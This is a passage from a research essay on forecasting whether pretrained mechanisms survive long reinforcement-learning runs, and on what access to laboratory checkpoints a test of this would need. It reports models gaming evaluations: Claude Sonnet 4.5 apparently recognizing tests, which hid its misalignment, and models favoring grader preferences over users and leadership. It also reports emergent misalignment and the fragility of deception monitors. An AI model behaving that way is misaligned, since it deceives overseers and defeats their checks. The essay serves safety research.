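They also allow experiments that a finished commercial model does not, such as ablating a feature, restarting from an earlier checkpoint or repeating a run with another seed. The final RL run for OLMo 3 7B Think took 9,760 GPU-hours. Nineteen reruns, enough to reach the 0.05 significance level under the simple argument about reruns, would take about 185,000 GPU-hours, or 79% of what pretraining took. Five would take under 49,000. This much compute is expensive for a university but feasible for a well-funded institute. In *Open by design* (2026), Ai2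 announced that new hardware was coming online under a $152 million program for open AI research, with the aim of letting others reuse and extend its training runs.

Low-dose experiments are also more informative when they find a change than when they don't. Suppose an experiment at ρ = 0.004 has a 15% chance of detecting a new mechanism taking over if gradual takeover is true, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if reuse is true. A positive result then favors takeover by 3 to 1, while a negative result favors reuse by only 0.95/0.85, or about 1.1 to 1. Even a positive result doesn't show how far the change will go, since RL might quickly replace a formatting habit and then change nothing else.

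A single well-controlled example in an open model is enough to show that some features in a base model go on to control behavior after further training, or to disprove a universal claim, such as that training never changes what an old feature does. Experiments on open models can also show which interpretability tools produce false positives, and which of two training methods changes a particular model more from the same starting point. If a tool misses a change that researchers planted in a small open model, we shouldn't trust its null results on a large one.

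A number measured in lightly trained models, such as a recovery fraction of 0.76, can't safely be used as an estimate for a frontier model at parity, and even the ranking of training methods could change with much more RL. We also can't infer from a released student that RL built nothing new in its teachers, or from a feature in a modern base model that ordinary text produced it. The riskiest inference is that a deception probe fitted to an open base model will keep working after long RL on agent tasks. Small amounts of RL, cautious settings and short tasks all make that inference look better supported than it is, so testing more open models with the same limitations won't average out the errors.

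## Which trends can be extrapolated, and how far?

Researchers might be able to estimate what RL does at parity by extrapolating from models with increasing amounts of RL, but not from a single lightly trained model. They have tested this kind of extrapolation on performance, where early measurements have predicted scores well at two to three times the RL compute used for the fit. Extrapolating from OLMo 3 32B Think to parity would go much further, since parity is 250 times its ρ of 0.004. Nobody seems to have published and tested a forecast for any measure of mechanisms.

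### The sigmoid law

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and measured its pass rate on 1,000 held-out problems every 100 steps. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here R is the pass rate after an amount C of RL compute, which they counted in GPU-hours. The other symbols are:

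- R₀, the pass rate before RL
- A, the ceiling that the pass rate approaches as compute grows without limit
- C_mid, the compute at which the model has made half of the gain from R₀ to A
- B, the steepness of the curve (a larger B concentrates the gain in a narrower range around C_mid)

The longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the measurements between 1,500 and 50,000 hours closely matched the later measurements and gave a ceiling of 0.645. For Llama 4 Scout, a larger model that uses only some of its weights for each token, a curve fitted up to 16,000 hours matched the results up to 45,000. Three runs of the same smaller experiment gave ceilings within about 0.015 of each other.

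These tests were less demanding than the increase in compute suggests. By the fitted values (C_mid ≈ 10,900 and B = 1.70), the 8-billion-parameter model had made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 hours and 98% by 100,000. Scout's share rose from 90% to 98%. The forecasts therefore show that one can predict how a curve levels off once it has started to, but they are weaker evidence that one can predict the whole curve from its steep part.

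The longest run probably also stopped well short of parity. Assuming the model was pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, ρ reached 0.3 if each RL step used 16 full-length attempts at each of 2,048 problems, but stayed below 0.02 if each step used only 2,048 attempts in total.

Forecasts of pretraining loss have reached much further. Marin's *About Delphi*, which describes a family of open models, reports forecasting the largest model's final loss to within 0.2% from models trained with 300 times less compute. In *Predict before you train* (2026), a law fitted to small particle-physics models predicted the loss of five larger ones, trained with up to 113 times the compute, to within 1%. But loss is unusually smooth because it averages over an enormous number of predictions, an advantage that a measure of one mechanism lacks.

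### Straight lines and unseen ceilings

Many RL runs end before the curve levels off. For these, Shen and colleagues used a simpler law in their chess study:

R(C) = R_ref + b log₁₀(C/C_ref)

Under a log-linear law, each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount, b, to the score. This law approximates the middle of the sigmoid. If q is the share of the total gain made so far, the sigmoid's slope on a logarithmic compute axis is proportional to q(1 − q). That product is 0.25 at the midpoint and 0.21 when q is 0.3 or 0.7, so the curve is nearly straight in between. At q = 0.93, the slope is about a quarter of its midpoint value.

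Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the two laws on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. They trained one copy on mathematics and another on mathematics and code, fitted both laws up to step 200, and continued training to step 350, by which point they had used nearly twice as much compute. The forecasts were highly reliable for mathematics benchmarks and the average over all benchmarks, but less reliable for coding and planning. Khatri and colleagues had run an easier test, using only problems like those in training.

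The two laws were often almost indistinguishable up to step 200. After that, the mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run leveled off and the straight line increasingly overestimated its scores. A good fit to the early data did not show which law would hold later.

The same problem makes it impossible to read a ceiling from a run that hasn't approached it. When C is far below C_mid, the sigmoid reduces to

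R(C) − R₀ ≈ (A − R₀) × (C/C_mid)^B

so a high ceiling with a late midpoint looks the same as a low ceiling with an early one. Take B = 1. One model will eventually gain 30 points and has its midpoint at 10,000 GPU-hours, while another will gain 60 and has its midpoint at 20,000. After 1,000 hours they have gained 2.7 and 2.9 points, a difference that noise would easily hide. After 100,000 hours they have gained 27 and 50.

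The estimated ceiling also depends on the assumed shape of the curve. Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law to the first 50,000 hours of their longest run and got a ceiling of 1.0, which would mean that the model eventually solves everything. Leaving out the first 5,000 hours lowered the ceiling to 0.74, still well above the roughly 0.65 at which the run levelled off.

A stable fit can still be wrong about the distant future. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), removing the last 30% of a run's data lowered the fitted ceiling by only 1.6%, but the paper still treats such fits as a supplement to long runs, not a substitute.

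### One curve, two explanations

Suppose researchers could forecast performance perfectly up to parity. They still wouldn't know whether pretrained mechanisms had survived. To see why, write q(C) for the share of the gain made so far and rearrange the sigmoid law:

R(C) = (1 − q) × R₀ + q × A

Let R₀ be 0.30 and A be 0.65. Under reuse, pretraining has built two strategies, which succeed 30% and 65% of the time, and q is how often the model picks the better one. Under replacement, the pretrained mechanism succeeds 30% of the time, a new mechanism built by RL succeeds 65% of the time, and q is the share of problems the new one handles. Both accounts give the same success rate at every value of C.

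In Cheng and colleagues' mathematical model of reuse, RL eventually changes only how often the network selects each strategy from a fixed library. Both the sigmoid and the log-linear law follow from this model as approximations over a limited range. So reuse is enough to explain the curves, but replacement could also produce them.

They compared 16 solutions from the base model with 16 from the RL model on each of 240 questions, using a language model to group the solutions by approach. RL reduced the average number of approaches per question from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the RL model's solutions used an approach that appeared in none of the base model's 16. This is weak evidence that RL produced new approaches, because an approach that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 samples.

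### Which internal trends would reveal most?

To forecast persistence, researchers have to extend a trend in the mechanisms themselves. The candidates are ranked here by how directly they bear on whether pretrained mechanisms still cause the behavior:

1. Damage done by removing base mechanisms. This tests the causal claim in the RL-trained model itself. If the damage falls toward that of removing random features, the old mechanisms are losing their role. The main risk is a backup that hides the damage.
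2. Recovery fraction. This is also a causal test, but it ranks lower because it takes place in the base model, where a low value may only reflect clumsy steering or rewired features.
3. Share of new features. A takeover by new features would raise it, so a rise would tell researchers where to look. But new features may have no effect on behavior, and RL could also build a new mechanism by connecting old features differently.
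4. Similarity of activations. A decline warns that probes may stop working. However, if one layer's activations rotate and the next layer's weights rotate to match, similarity falls although the computation is the same.
5. Changed weights. They are the easiest to count, but the count doesn't show which mechanisms changed.

The recovery fraction and the damage from removing the old features are most useful together. If the recovery fraction falls but removing the old features does as much damage as before, RL has probably rewired those features instead of replacing them. If both fall, replacement becomes more likely.

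The easiest trends to extrapolate may be the least informative. The distance the weights travel grows with the square root of the number of steps if successive updates point in random directions, and in proportion to the number of steps if they all point the same way. Either trend would be smooth because the distance sums over billions of weights. But the effect of removing one mechanism could change abruptly, and even an accurate forecast of weight movement would not predict that change.

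### A worked forecast with invented numbers

Suppose researchers measure recovery fractions of 0.90, 0.84 and 0.78 at ρ = 0.1%, 1% and 10%. These numbers are invented. The fraction falls by 0.06 with each tenfold increase in RL, so a log-linear fit gives

f(ρ) = 0.72 − 0.06 log₁₀ ρ

and predicts 0.72 at parity. Now suppose instead that a new mechanism takes over around ρ = 0.4:

f(ρ) = (0.72 − 0.06 log₁₀ ρ) / (1 + (ρ/0.4)⁶)

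The extra term is too small to matter at the three measured ratios, where the two models agree to two decimal places. At parity, however, one model predicts that most of the gain is still recoverable, and the other predicts that almost none is.

| ρ | Measured (invented) | Log-linear model | Threshold model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
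| 0.2 | – | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 0.3 | – | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 0.4 | – | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| 1 | – | 0.72 | 0.00 |

More measurements below ρ = 0.1 wouldn't help separate the two models, and doubling the RL to ρ = 0.2 would barely help. A measurement at ρ = 0.3 would separate them if reruns differ by only a few hundredths, and one at ρ = 0.4 would separate them easily. But a value of 0.75 at ρ = 0.3 would rule out only this threshold, because a threshold model with its break at ρ = 0.8 would also predict 0.75 at that point, and then 0.15 at parity.

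Caballero, Jaini and colleagues found a similar limit in a much simpler setting (*Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, 2026). They trained small networks on a task where the answer depends on a few hidden bits of the input, and performance doesn't visibly improve for the first few hundred steps. Their scaling law, which allows a trend to bend, predicted the later improvement, but noiseless simulations showed that this works only if some of the fitted points lie close enough to the bend. They also averaged more than 100 runs for each point, which nobody could afford for RL at frontier scale.

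A different measurement could reveal the threshold earlier, without any more RL. At each of the three ratios, researchers would remove the old mechanisms from the RL model and measure how much of RL's gain remains. If 4% remains every time, there is no sign of a growing backup. If 4%, 12% and 36% remain, the share is tripling with each tenfold increase in ρ. Something else in the network is then getting better at the task, and it could account for nearly all of the gain by parity. The recovery fraction could miss this because it is measured in the base model, which lacks the backup. However, a takeover could still happen without this early sign, for example if the new mechanism developed only after ρ had passed 0.1.

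Even if the log-linear model is correct, its forecast is less precise than it looks. If reruns have a standard deviation of 0.02, the standard error for a new run at parity is

0.02 × √(1 + 1/3 + 2²/2) ≈ 0.037

which gives a 95% interval from about 0.65 to 0.79. The last term under the root comes from the distance: parity lies two tenfold steps from the middle of the data. This interval includes no allowance for the possibility that the model has the wrong shape.

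### What can break a trend?

The choice of horizontal axis can change the estimated ceiling. Cheng and colleagues fitted the sigmoid law to the same coding scores twice, against GPU-hours and against training steps. The estimated ceiling was 48.5% with GPU-hours and 38.0% with steps. GPU-hours per step increased during the run as the model wrote longer answers, so the curve had a different shape on each axis.

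The choice also affects where parity lies. Khatri and colleagues, citing DeepSeek, put R1-Zero's RL at 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of pretraining, whereas Epoch AI estimated about 20%, measured in operations. RL usually needs more GPU time per operation than pretraining, so the GPU-hour percentage should be the higher of the two. R1's true ρ may therefore be well below 0.2.

The best axis for extrapolating a mechanism trend is the one that tracks whatever drives the change. Suppose a takeover depends on the number of weight updates and occurs at ρ = 0.4. If a developer doubles the length of each attempt and changes nothing else, each update uses twice as many operations, so the takeover occurs at ρ = 0.8. Researchers should plot mechanism trends against both ρ and the summed learning rate to see which axis makes runs with different settings line up.

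**Reversals.** A rising trend can turn around, as the rate of instrumental responses did in OLMo 3. Caballero and colleagues describe such reversals as the sum of two power laws:

y = b x^(−c) + g x^h

As x grows, the first term shrinks and the second increases. While the second term is still small, the data look like a steady decline and contain almost no information for estimating g or h.

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, point out that scores on individual tasks can improve, level off or get worse with scale, and that no simple family of curves fits all of these patterns. They trained a neural network on the histories of many open models to predict future scores, which reduced the average error across 66 tasks from 3.56 to 1.99 percentage points. A similar approach could work for mechanisms, but it would first need many measurements of them from long RL runs.

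**Changes of recipe.** In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, computing the final layer's outputs in 32-bit precision raised one recipe's ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Allowing longer answers moved the midpoint from about 2,500 to 11,300 GPU-hours but raised the ceiling from 0.610 to 0.645, so the recipe that looked worse early ended up ahead. Their version of DeepSeek's GRPO recipe became unstable after 6,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the stable part of the run would not have predicted this, but the growing share of answers cut off at the length limit was a warning.

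**Changes of task.** Suppose the base model's mechanisms can recover 85% of RL's gain in mathematics but only 50% of its gain in agent work. (These numbers are also invented.) If agent work provides a tenth of the total gain early in training and half of it later, the overall recovery fraction falls from 0.815 to 0.675, even though nothing has changed within either domain. The fall would look like new mechanisms gradually taking over. Researchers can avoid this mistake by reporting each domain separately and keeping the test problems fixed.

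### Forecast first, then test

The Delphi forecast is a useful precedent because Marin registered it before the large run finished. A similar test for mechanisms could go as follows:

1. Fix the recipe, the horizontal axis, the test problems and the base mechanisms to remove. Choose measures that can change before behavior does. Marin fitted its law to the probabilities of correct answers because benchmark scores stayed near chance in small models while those probabilities improved smoothly. For backtracking, the equivalent is how much removing the doubt feature lowers the probability of "Wait", as well as whether the model goes back.

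2. Test the method on existing runs. Researchers hide the largest run, predict it from the smaller ones, and record how the error grows with distance. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025), such a test on a 12-billion-parameter model showed that forecasts were useful only from models within about a factor of 100 of its compute.

3. Publish at least two forecasts, one smooth and one with a threshold at a stated ρ, together with their intervals. Standard intervals are likely to be too narrow. In a simulation reported in *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, nominal 95% intervals achieved only 61% joint coverage at larger, held-out scales. Researchers should widen theirs until they cover the errors from the previous step.

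4. Carry out the larger run with several seeds, and have people who don't know the forecasts measure the mechanisms. The published plan should also state what happens if the run becomes unstable or the developers have to change the recipe, so that nobody can discard an unwelcome result afterwards.

5. Score the forecasts and publish the misses. In the invented example, suppose the recovery fraction at ρ = 0.3 is 0.73 and both forecasts have a standard error of 0.03. The result is about 70 times as likely under the log-linear model, which predicted 0.75, as under the threshold model, which predicted 0.64. It doesn't distinguish the log-linear model from one with a threshold at 0.8.

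6. Refit and forecast again, further out. Five threefold steps take ρ from 0.01 to 2.4, and each step is about as long as the longest tested forecasts of RL performance. If researchers keep extending the same run, this costs little more than going straight to 2.4, apart from the repeated measurements.

Extending one run tests whether a trend continues with more RL, but not whether it holds for a larger model. Researchers should therefore also hold out a run on a bigger base model and publish a forecast for it. This is a harder test. Khatri and colleagues found that the sigmoid shape carried over from their 8-billion-parameter model to the larger Scout model, but the ceiling rose from 0.645 to 0.71, and they had to fit Scout's early results to find the new ceiling.

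## What would access to laboratories' own training runs add?

Testing a forecast made from small runs requires a large run, and only the laboratories have runs with frontier-scale RL. They also have the base models those runs started from, the tasks and rewards, and records of how much compute each stage used. No laboratory seems to have published a test of whether pretrained mechanisms persist using this material. Some have published parts of such a test, and in late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began letting a few outside groups work with internal checkpoints and records.

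### The smallest package that would allow a test

A minimal test needs five sets of weights and some supporting information:

| Item | What researchers lose without it |
|---|---|
| Base model, from the end of pretraining | They can't show that any mechanism came from pretraining |
| Checkpoint from just before RL | They may blame RL for changes that SFT or mid-training made |
| Three RL checkpoints, for example at ρ = 0.1, 0.3 and 1 | With only the last one, they can't tell a gradual decline from a sudden break |
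| Permission to read and change activations | They can study behavior, but not its causes |
| A few hundred held-out training tasks, with their graders | They have to use public problems, which may not exercise what RL trained |
| Compute, weight updates and learning rates up to each checkpoint | They can put the checkpoints in order, but can't compare them with other models |
| A dated log of changes to the recipe | They may mistake the effect of a new task or setting for a threshold |

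Only the base model and permission to change activations have no substitute. If the laboratory withholds its tasks, researchers can still test a mechanism such as the doubt feature on public mathematics problems, but their conclusion won't cover the long agent tasks that probably used much of the RL compute.

The compute record can be rough. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists compute and training information among the things the company can't share publicly because they are commercially sensitive. But a statement that ρ was between 0.5 and 2 would be enough to place a checkpoint near parity, without revealing the size of the run or the number of processors.

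Intermediate checkpoints are also useful for ordinary safety testing. Apollo Research tests whether models scheme against their developers. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught some recent incidents, which arose much earlier in development. A laboratory that keeps checkpoints for such tests already has some of the material a persistence study needs.

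The causal tests are cheap. Suppose the model has 100 billion active parameters and researchers test 500 problems under 8 conditions at each of the five checkpoints, with 10,000 tokens per solution. That takes

500 × 8 × 5 × 10,000 × 2 × 10¹¹ = 4 × 10¹⁹ operations

which is less than a millionth of a training run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations. What stands in the way is permission and staff time.

### What have laboratories published about their own models?

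In 2024, Anthropic used a crosscoder to compare Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with its base model and found that they shared most features. The comparison covered only the models before and after post-training, and Anthropic did not disclose how much RL was used. A feature found in both models may also have lost its effect during post-training.

OpenAI also tested effects. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) studied why training a model on a narrow fault, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, can make it malicious in unrelated conversations. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from the GPT-4o base model as it processed pretraining text. They applied the same autoencoder to the finished chat model before and after fine-tuning it on 6,000 faulty answers. They steered the model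 with the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most and picked the ten that controlled the misalignment most strongly.

The strongest of the ten features responds to quotes from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Adding its direction to GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed them. So a direction found in the base model still influenced behavior after a frontier laboratory's full post-training. It is less certain that the feature caused the fine-tuned models' misbehavior, because subtracting a large multiple of the direction can push the feature below its normal level and suppress misbehavior that has another cause.

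The study is also limited as evidence about heavy RL, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much RL GPT-4o received, and the fine-tuning in these experiments was brief and supervised. Wang and colleagues expected standard autoencoders to work because the fine-tuning was short, and they suggest that longer post-training might require crosscoders.

Wang and colleagues ran RL on a reasoning model, o3-mini, rewarding it for inaccurate answers. It became broadly misaligned, and its written reasoning sometimes adopted a "bad boy" persona. They reason that the reward, a single number per answer, carries too little information to specify a malicious character, so RL was perhaps drawing on a representation the model already had. That fits the reuse of a pretrained mechanism, but o3-mini had already been through RL before the experiment, so the representation need not have come from pretraining. The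 evidence here was also limited to the model's outputs, with no measurement of its features. Later checkpoints became increasingly incoherent, so the researchers analyzed earlier ones.

OpenAI may already have what it needs for a better test. If o1 and o3 started from GPT-4o's base, as their similar pretraining losses suggest, the company could run its existing autoencoder on all three models and repeat the steering and ablation experiments. The comparison would cover two very different amounts of RL, since o3 probably received about ten times as much as o1. The test wouldn't work if o3's base was trained separately, because features from one network don't carry over to another.

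Anthropic's published work on recent models mostly supports audits before release. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 post from a Google DeepMind team, describes the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's measured rate of misalignment had dropped to 0%, apparently because it recognized the tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. This shows that the direction affects the finished model's behavior, but not whether the awareness came from pretraining text about exams and experiments or from RL, which tests the model repeatedly.

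Anthropic could find out by extracting the direction again from the base model and subtracting it from the finished model. If misalignment again rises to around 8%, and subtracting random directions has no such effect, the finished model probably still uses the pretrained feature. If the rate stays at zero, RL has either rotated the feature or created another.

*White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic trained an autoencoder on a post-training snapshot of the model, which was released in 2026. The autoencoder's features include "strategic manipulation" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". An autoencoder trained at that point is well suited to monitoring the later model, but not to showing which features came from pretraining.

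*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that Anthropic used in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6. One copy of the model is trained to describe an activation in words, and a second copy is trained to rebuild the activation from that description. The tool revealed cases where Claude believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. Using it to compare checkpoints would take some care because both copies start from the model under study. If researchers trained a new pair for each checkpoint, a change in the descriptions might come from the copy that writes them rather than from the activations.

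An earlier Anthropic method looks more suitable. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues) starts with a dictionary trained on the model before fine-tuning, then fine-tunes the dictionary itself. Because each feature starts from a known feature in the original dictionary, researchers can follow it through training without matching features between two separately trained dictionaries.

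Laboratories have also tracked behavior through RL. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites joint work with OpenAI in which models increasingly favored what a grader would prefer over what users or OpenAI's leadership wanted as RL progressed. This behavior would be a good subject for a persistence test. Pretraining text is full of people who try to please examiners, so pretraining could plausibly have produced a mechanism for it, and RL put strong pressure on the models to develop a better one.

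None of this published work removes a base model's mechanisms at successive checkpoints of a long RL run with a known ρ, so it can't show whether those mechanisms persist near parity.

Anthropic's current interpretability priorities give reasons both for and against studying persistence across a whole training run. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team has moved away from its long-term goal of fully understanding a network's mechanisms, and towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models now do more of their thinking without writing it down, so monitors that read activations have become more important. A loss of persistence would damage those monitors, which makes the question more urgent. But a whole-run study resembles the older research program, and it might find nothing that helps with the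 next release.

### Who should run the test?

A laboratory could analyze its own run and publish the result. Its staff know the model and nothing sensitive has to leave the building. The weakness is selective reporting. Suppose a finding of persistence has a 90% chance under reuse and a 40% chance under takeover. One such finding favors reuse by 0.9/0.4, or 2.25 to 1. If the laboratory quietly studies three models and publishes only a favorable one, the ratio falls to

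(1 − 0.1³) / (1 − 0.6³) ≈ 1.3

treating the three results as independent. Three favorable results out of three, with a promise beforehand to publish them all, would favor reuse by about 11 to 1. Laboratories have some reason to prefer a favorable answer, since their own audits depend on it.

Outsiders could instead write the analysis and send the code to the laboratory to run. The minimal test has 40 combinations of condition and checkpoint, so its main result is 40 percentages, which is far too little information to reveal anything useful about the weights. The outsiders would first need to develop the code on an open model, and the laboratory would have to inspect it. To guard against files being swapped later, the laboratory can publish a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint of a file) when it saves each checkpoint. The hash proves that a file hasn't changed, but not that the laboratory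 labeled it correctly.

This arrangement suits ablations researchers have chosen in advance. It works less well for finding new features, because someone has to read the text that activates a feature, form a guess about it and try another experiment.

Working on the laboratory's premises allows that kind of search. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026) argues that such arrangements allow deeper and more flexible assessments under stronger security controls. Several such arrangements now exist. Anthropic has begun giving "employee-like" access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two other groups in November.

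OpenAI's terms for outside organizations' access come close to what a persistence test needs. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes them. METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest RL run so far. Its access includes "sampling relevant checkpoints" and records of the model's attempts during training. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyze model internals, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers monitor and debug training runs. Apollo Research gets selected training checkpoints and training data.

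One group thus has checkpoints from the right run, and another has the right tools. They could do the minimal test together if OpenAI allowed it and also provided the base model and the compute record. "Sampling" probably means generating text from the checkpoints, which wouldn't allow METR to ablate anything.

The conditions also limit what these groups can publish. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from the nonprofit research lab Transluce, describes its conditions in unusual detail. Transluce gets six weeks with a handful of models. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for further access and can ask for redactions, though an unredacted report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce takes no payment, keeps editorial control and will report which requests OpenAI declined. But it can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses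 only internally. Such a rule would seriously hinder a persistence study, because the model with the most RL may be one that the laboratory hasn't released.

Transluce adds that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. In early December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo Research thought OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's project, possibly too much for the group to reach a definitive finding.

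Some redactions would do little harm. If OpenAI removed the description of a feature but left the effect of ablating it, readers could still judge whether the feature persisted. But they couldn't relate the result to any other model without ρ. Before the work starts, the two sides should agree on a short list of numbers to publish whatever the results.

The last option is to release the checkpoints after a delay. Anyone could then repeat the analysis, try other tools and look for mistakes, as researchers can already do with OLMo 3. Storage is manageable, since five checkpoints of a trillion-parameter model take about 10 terabytes at 16 bits per weight. The main drawback is the security risk, because a laboratory can't recall weights it has released and a base model hasn't been trained to refuse dangerous requests. A long delay reduces the danger if open models have caught up by then, but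 it also means that the checkpoints come from an older training run, which probably used less RL.

| Form of access | Security risk | Cost | Independence | Room for selective reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory publishes its own analysis | Very low | Staff time | Low | High, unless it commits to publish beforehand |
| Outsiders send code | Low | Code review and some compute | Moderate to high for a fixed test | Low if the plan and hashes are public |
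| Outsiders work on the premises | Moderate | Months of work by both sides | Moderate, depending on the terms | Moderate, through redactions and refused requests |
| Delayed release | High for strong models | Low for the laboratory | High | Low for the released run, but the laboratory chooses which run |

Sending the laboratory code to run is probably the best starting point for this question. The causal tests are short and easy to specify, and a laboratory couldn't cite the risk of leaking weights as a reason not to report 40 percentages. If the tests show that the old mechanisms have lost their effect, researchers should then work on the premises to find what replaced them.

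### Do any rules require this access?

The European Union has the most developed rules. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI has a safety and security chapter, which the European Commission says is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. Drafters discussed dropping independent external evaluation, but the final version requires it, according to *European Union publishes its general purpose AI code of practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

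Requiring outside evaluation of a model doesn't by itself give evaluators access to its base model or RL checkpoints. They could test only the finished model, which is enough for many risks but not for this question. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* also describes two exemptions. A provider can skip external evaluation if it can't find a qualified evaluator, or if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. Similarity is judged partly by comparable benchmark scores, but two models can have the same scores while one relies on pretrained mechanisms and the other on mechanisms that RL built.

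Signing the code is voluntary, since providers may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission, however, can enforce the rules from 2 August 2026, including by requesting information and access to models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It might not use that power to ask for old checkpoints, because regulators usually want to know if a particular product is dangerous, and whether pretrained mechanisms persist is a question about training in general.

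Auditing proposals offer a more natural route to this access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify developers' stated safety claims. For example, a developer that relies on a deception probe could claim that ablating the feature behind the probe changes the model's behavior at least 80% as much after RL as before. Testing that claim would give the evaluator a good reason to ask for the pre-RL checkpoint. GovAI recommends continuous assessments of model alignment, among other areas, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Reports on that schedule could show whether such a claim still holds as a long training run continues.

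### What can a single run establish?

A frontier run happens once, so researchers can't directly see how much the result would change with another random seed. Testing more problems doesn't show this, because it reduces only the error in measuring this particular model. Testing forty features instead of one doesn't show it either, because a single unusual run may have shifted them all.

Small reruns can supply a provisional rerun band. Suppose ablating the doubt feature prevents 67% of backtracking after errors before RL and 40% at parity, a drop of 0.27. Researchers repeat a scaled-down version of the recipe six times, and the drop varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the frontier recipe varies as much, the 95% margin for a single run is

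2.57 × 0.05 ≈ 0.13

where 2.57 is the usual multiplier for a standard deviation estimated from six runs. The drop of 0.27 is well outside this margin. To explain it by chance, the frontier run would have to be about twice as variable as the small ones, which is possible but something researchers can check by seeing whether the variation grows between, say, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters.

The same margin makes persistence harder to establish than its loss. If the largest acceptable drop is 0.10, even an observed drop of zero would be inconclusive, because the interval would run from −0.13 to 0.13 and so include drops above 0.10. With a limit of 0.20, an observed drop below 0.07 would support persistence and one above 0.33 would contradict it. The drop of 0.27 would be a real loss, but it could be larger or smaller than the limit.

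Laboratories can also branch the frontier run. Repeating the last 1% of training with several seeds takes little compute, but the branches differ less than complete runs do. Successive frontier models are more informative, even though their recipes differ. If the effect of a mechanism chosen in advance falls by a similar amount in four of them, an unlucky seed is no longer a plausible explanation for the drop.

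Recipes also change during a run. Cursor made harder tasks for Composer 2.5 as training went on, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI temporarily paused some RL training in summer 2026 over safety and security concerns. If a mechanism loses its effect after such a change or pause, the cause may be new tasks or settings rather than the growing amount of RL. The laboratory can save a checkpoint just before each change and train a short branch from it under the old recipe. If the ablation effect falls from 0.65 to 0.45 in the main run but stays at 0.63 in the branch, the change of recipe caused most of the fall.

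The tools may also be less reliable on large models, because a dictionary has to represent far more concepts. Refitting the dictionary takes most of the compute in the analysis. OpenAI trained its GPT-4o autoencoder on 136 billion tokens. For the model with 100 billion active parameters, just running that much text through the first half of the network takes about 1.4 × 10²² operations, some 300 times as many as all the ablation tests together. Researchers then have to interpret the features, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that long transcripts produce too many feature activations to read through, many of them uninformative.

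A calibration test can show how much of a low score comes from the tool's limitations. Researchers choose an ability the base model is known to have, disable the mechanism behind it, and try to restore the ability using only the dictionary's features. If they recover 75% of the lost performance, a recovery fraction of 0.60 after RL might correspond to a true value of about 0.60/0.75, or 0.80. The correction is crude, because the tool may do worse on long reasoning than on the simpler behavior, but it would keep people from attributing every shortfall to a new mechanism.

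A run completed months earlier could still give a fair test if the laboratory released its checkpoints in stages. Outside researchers would first receive only the base model. They would choose the mechanisms, set the limits and publish forecasts before opening any RL checkpoint. The laboratory would then give them the RL checkpoints in shuffled order, with the labels removed. Longer solutions might reveal which checkpoints came later, but the researchers would have much less freedom to find the trend they expected.
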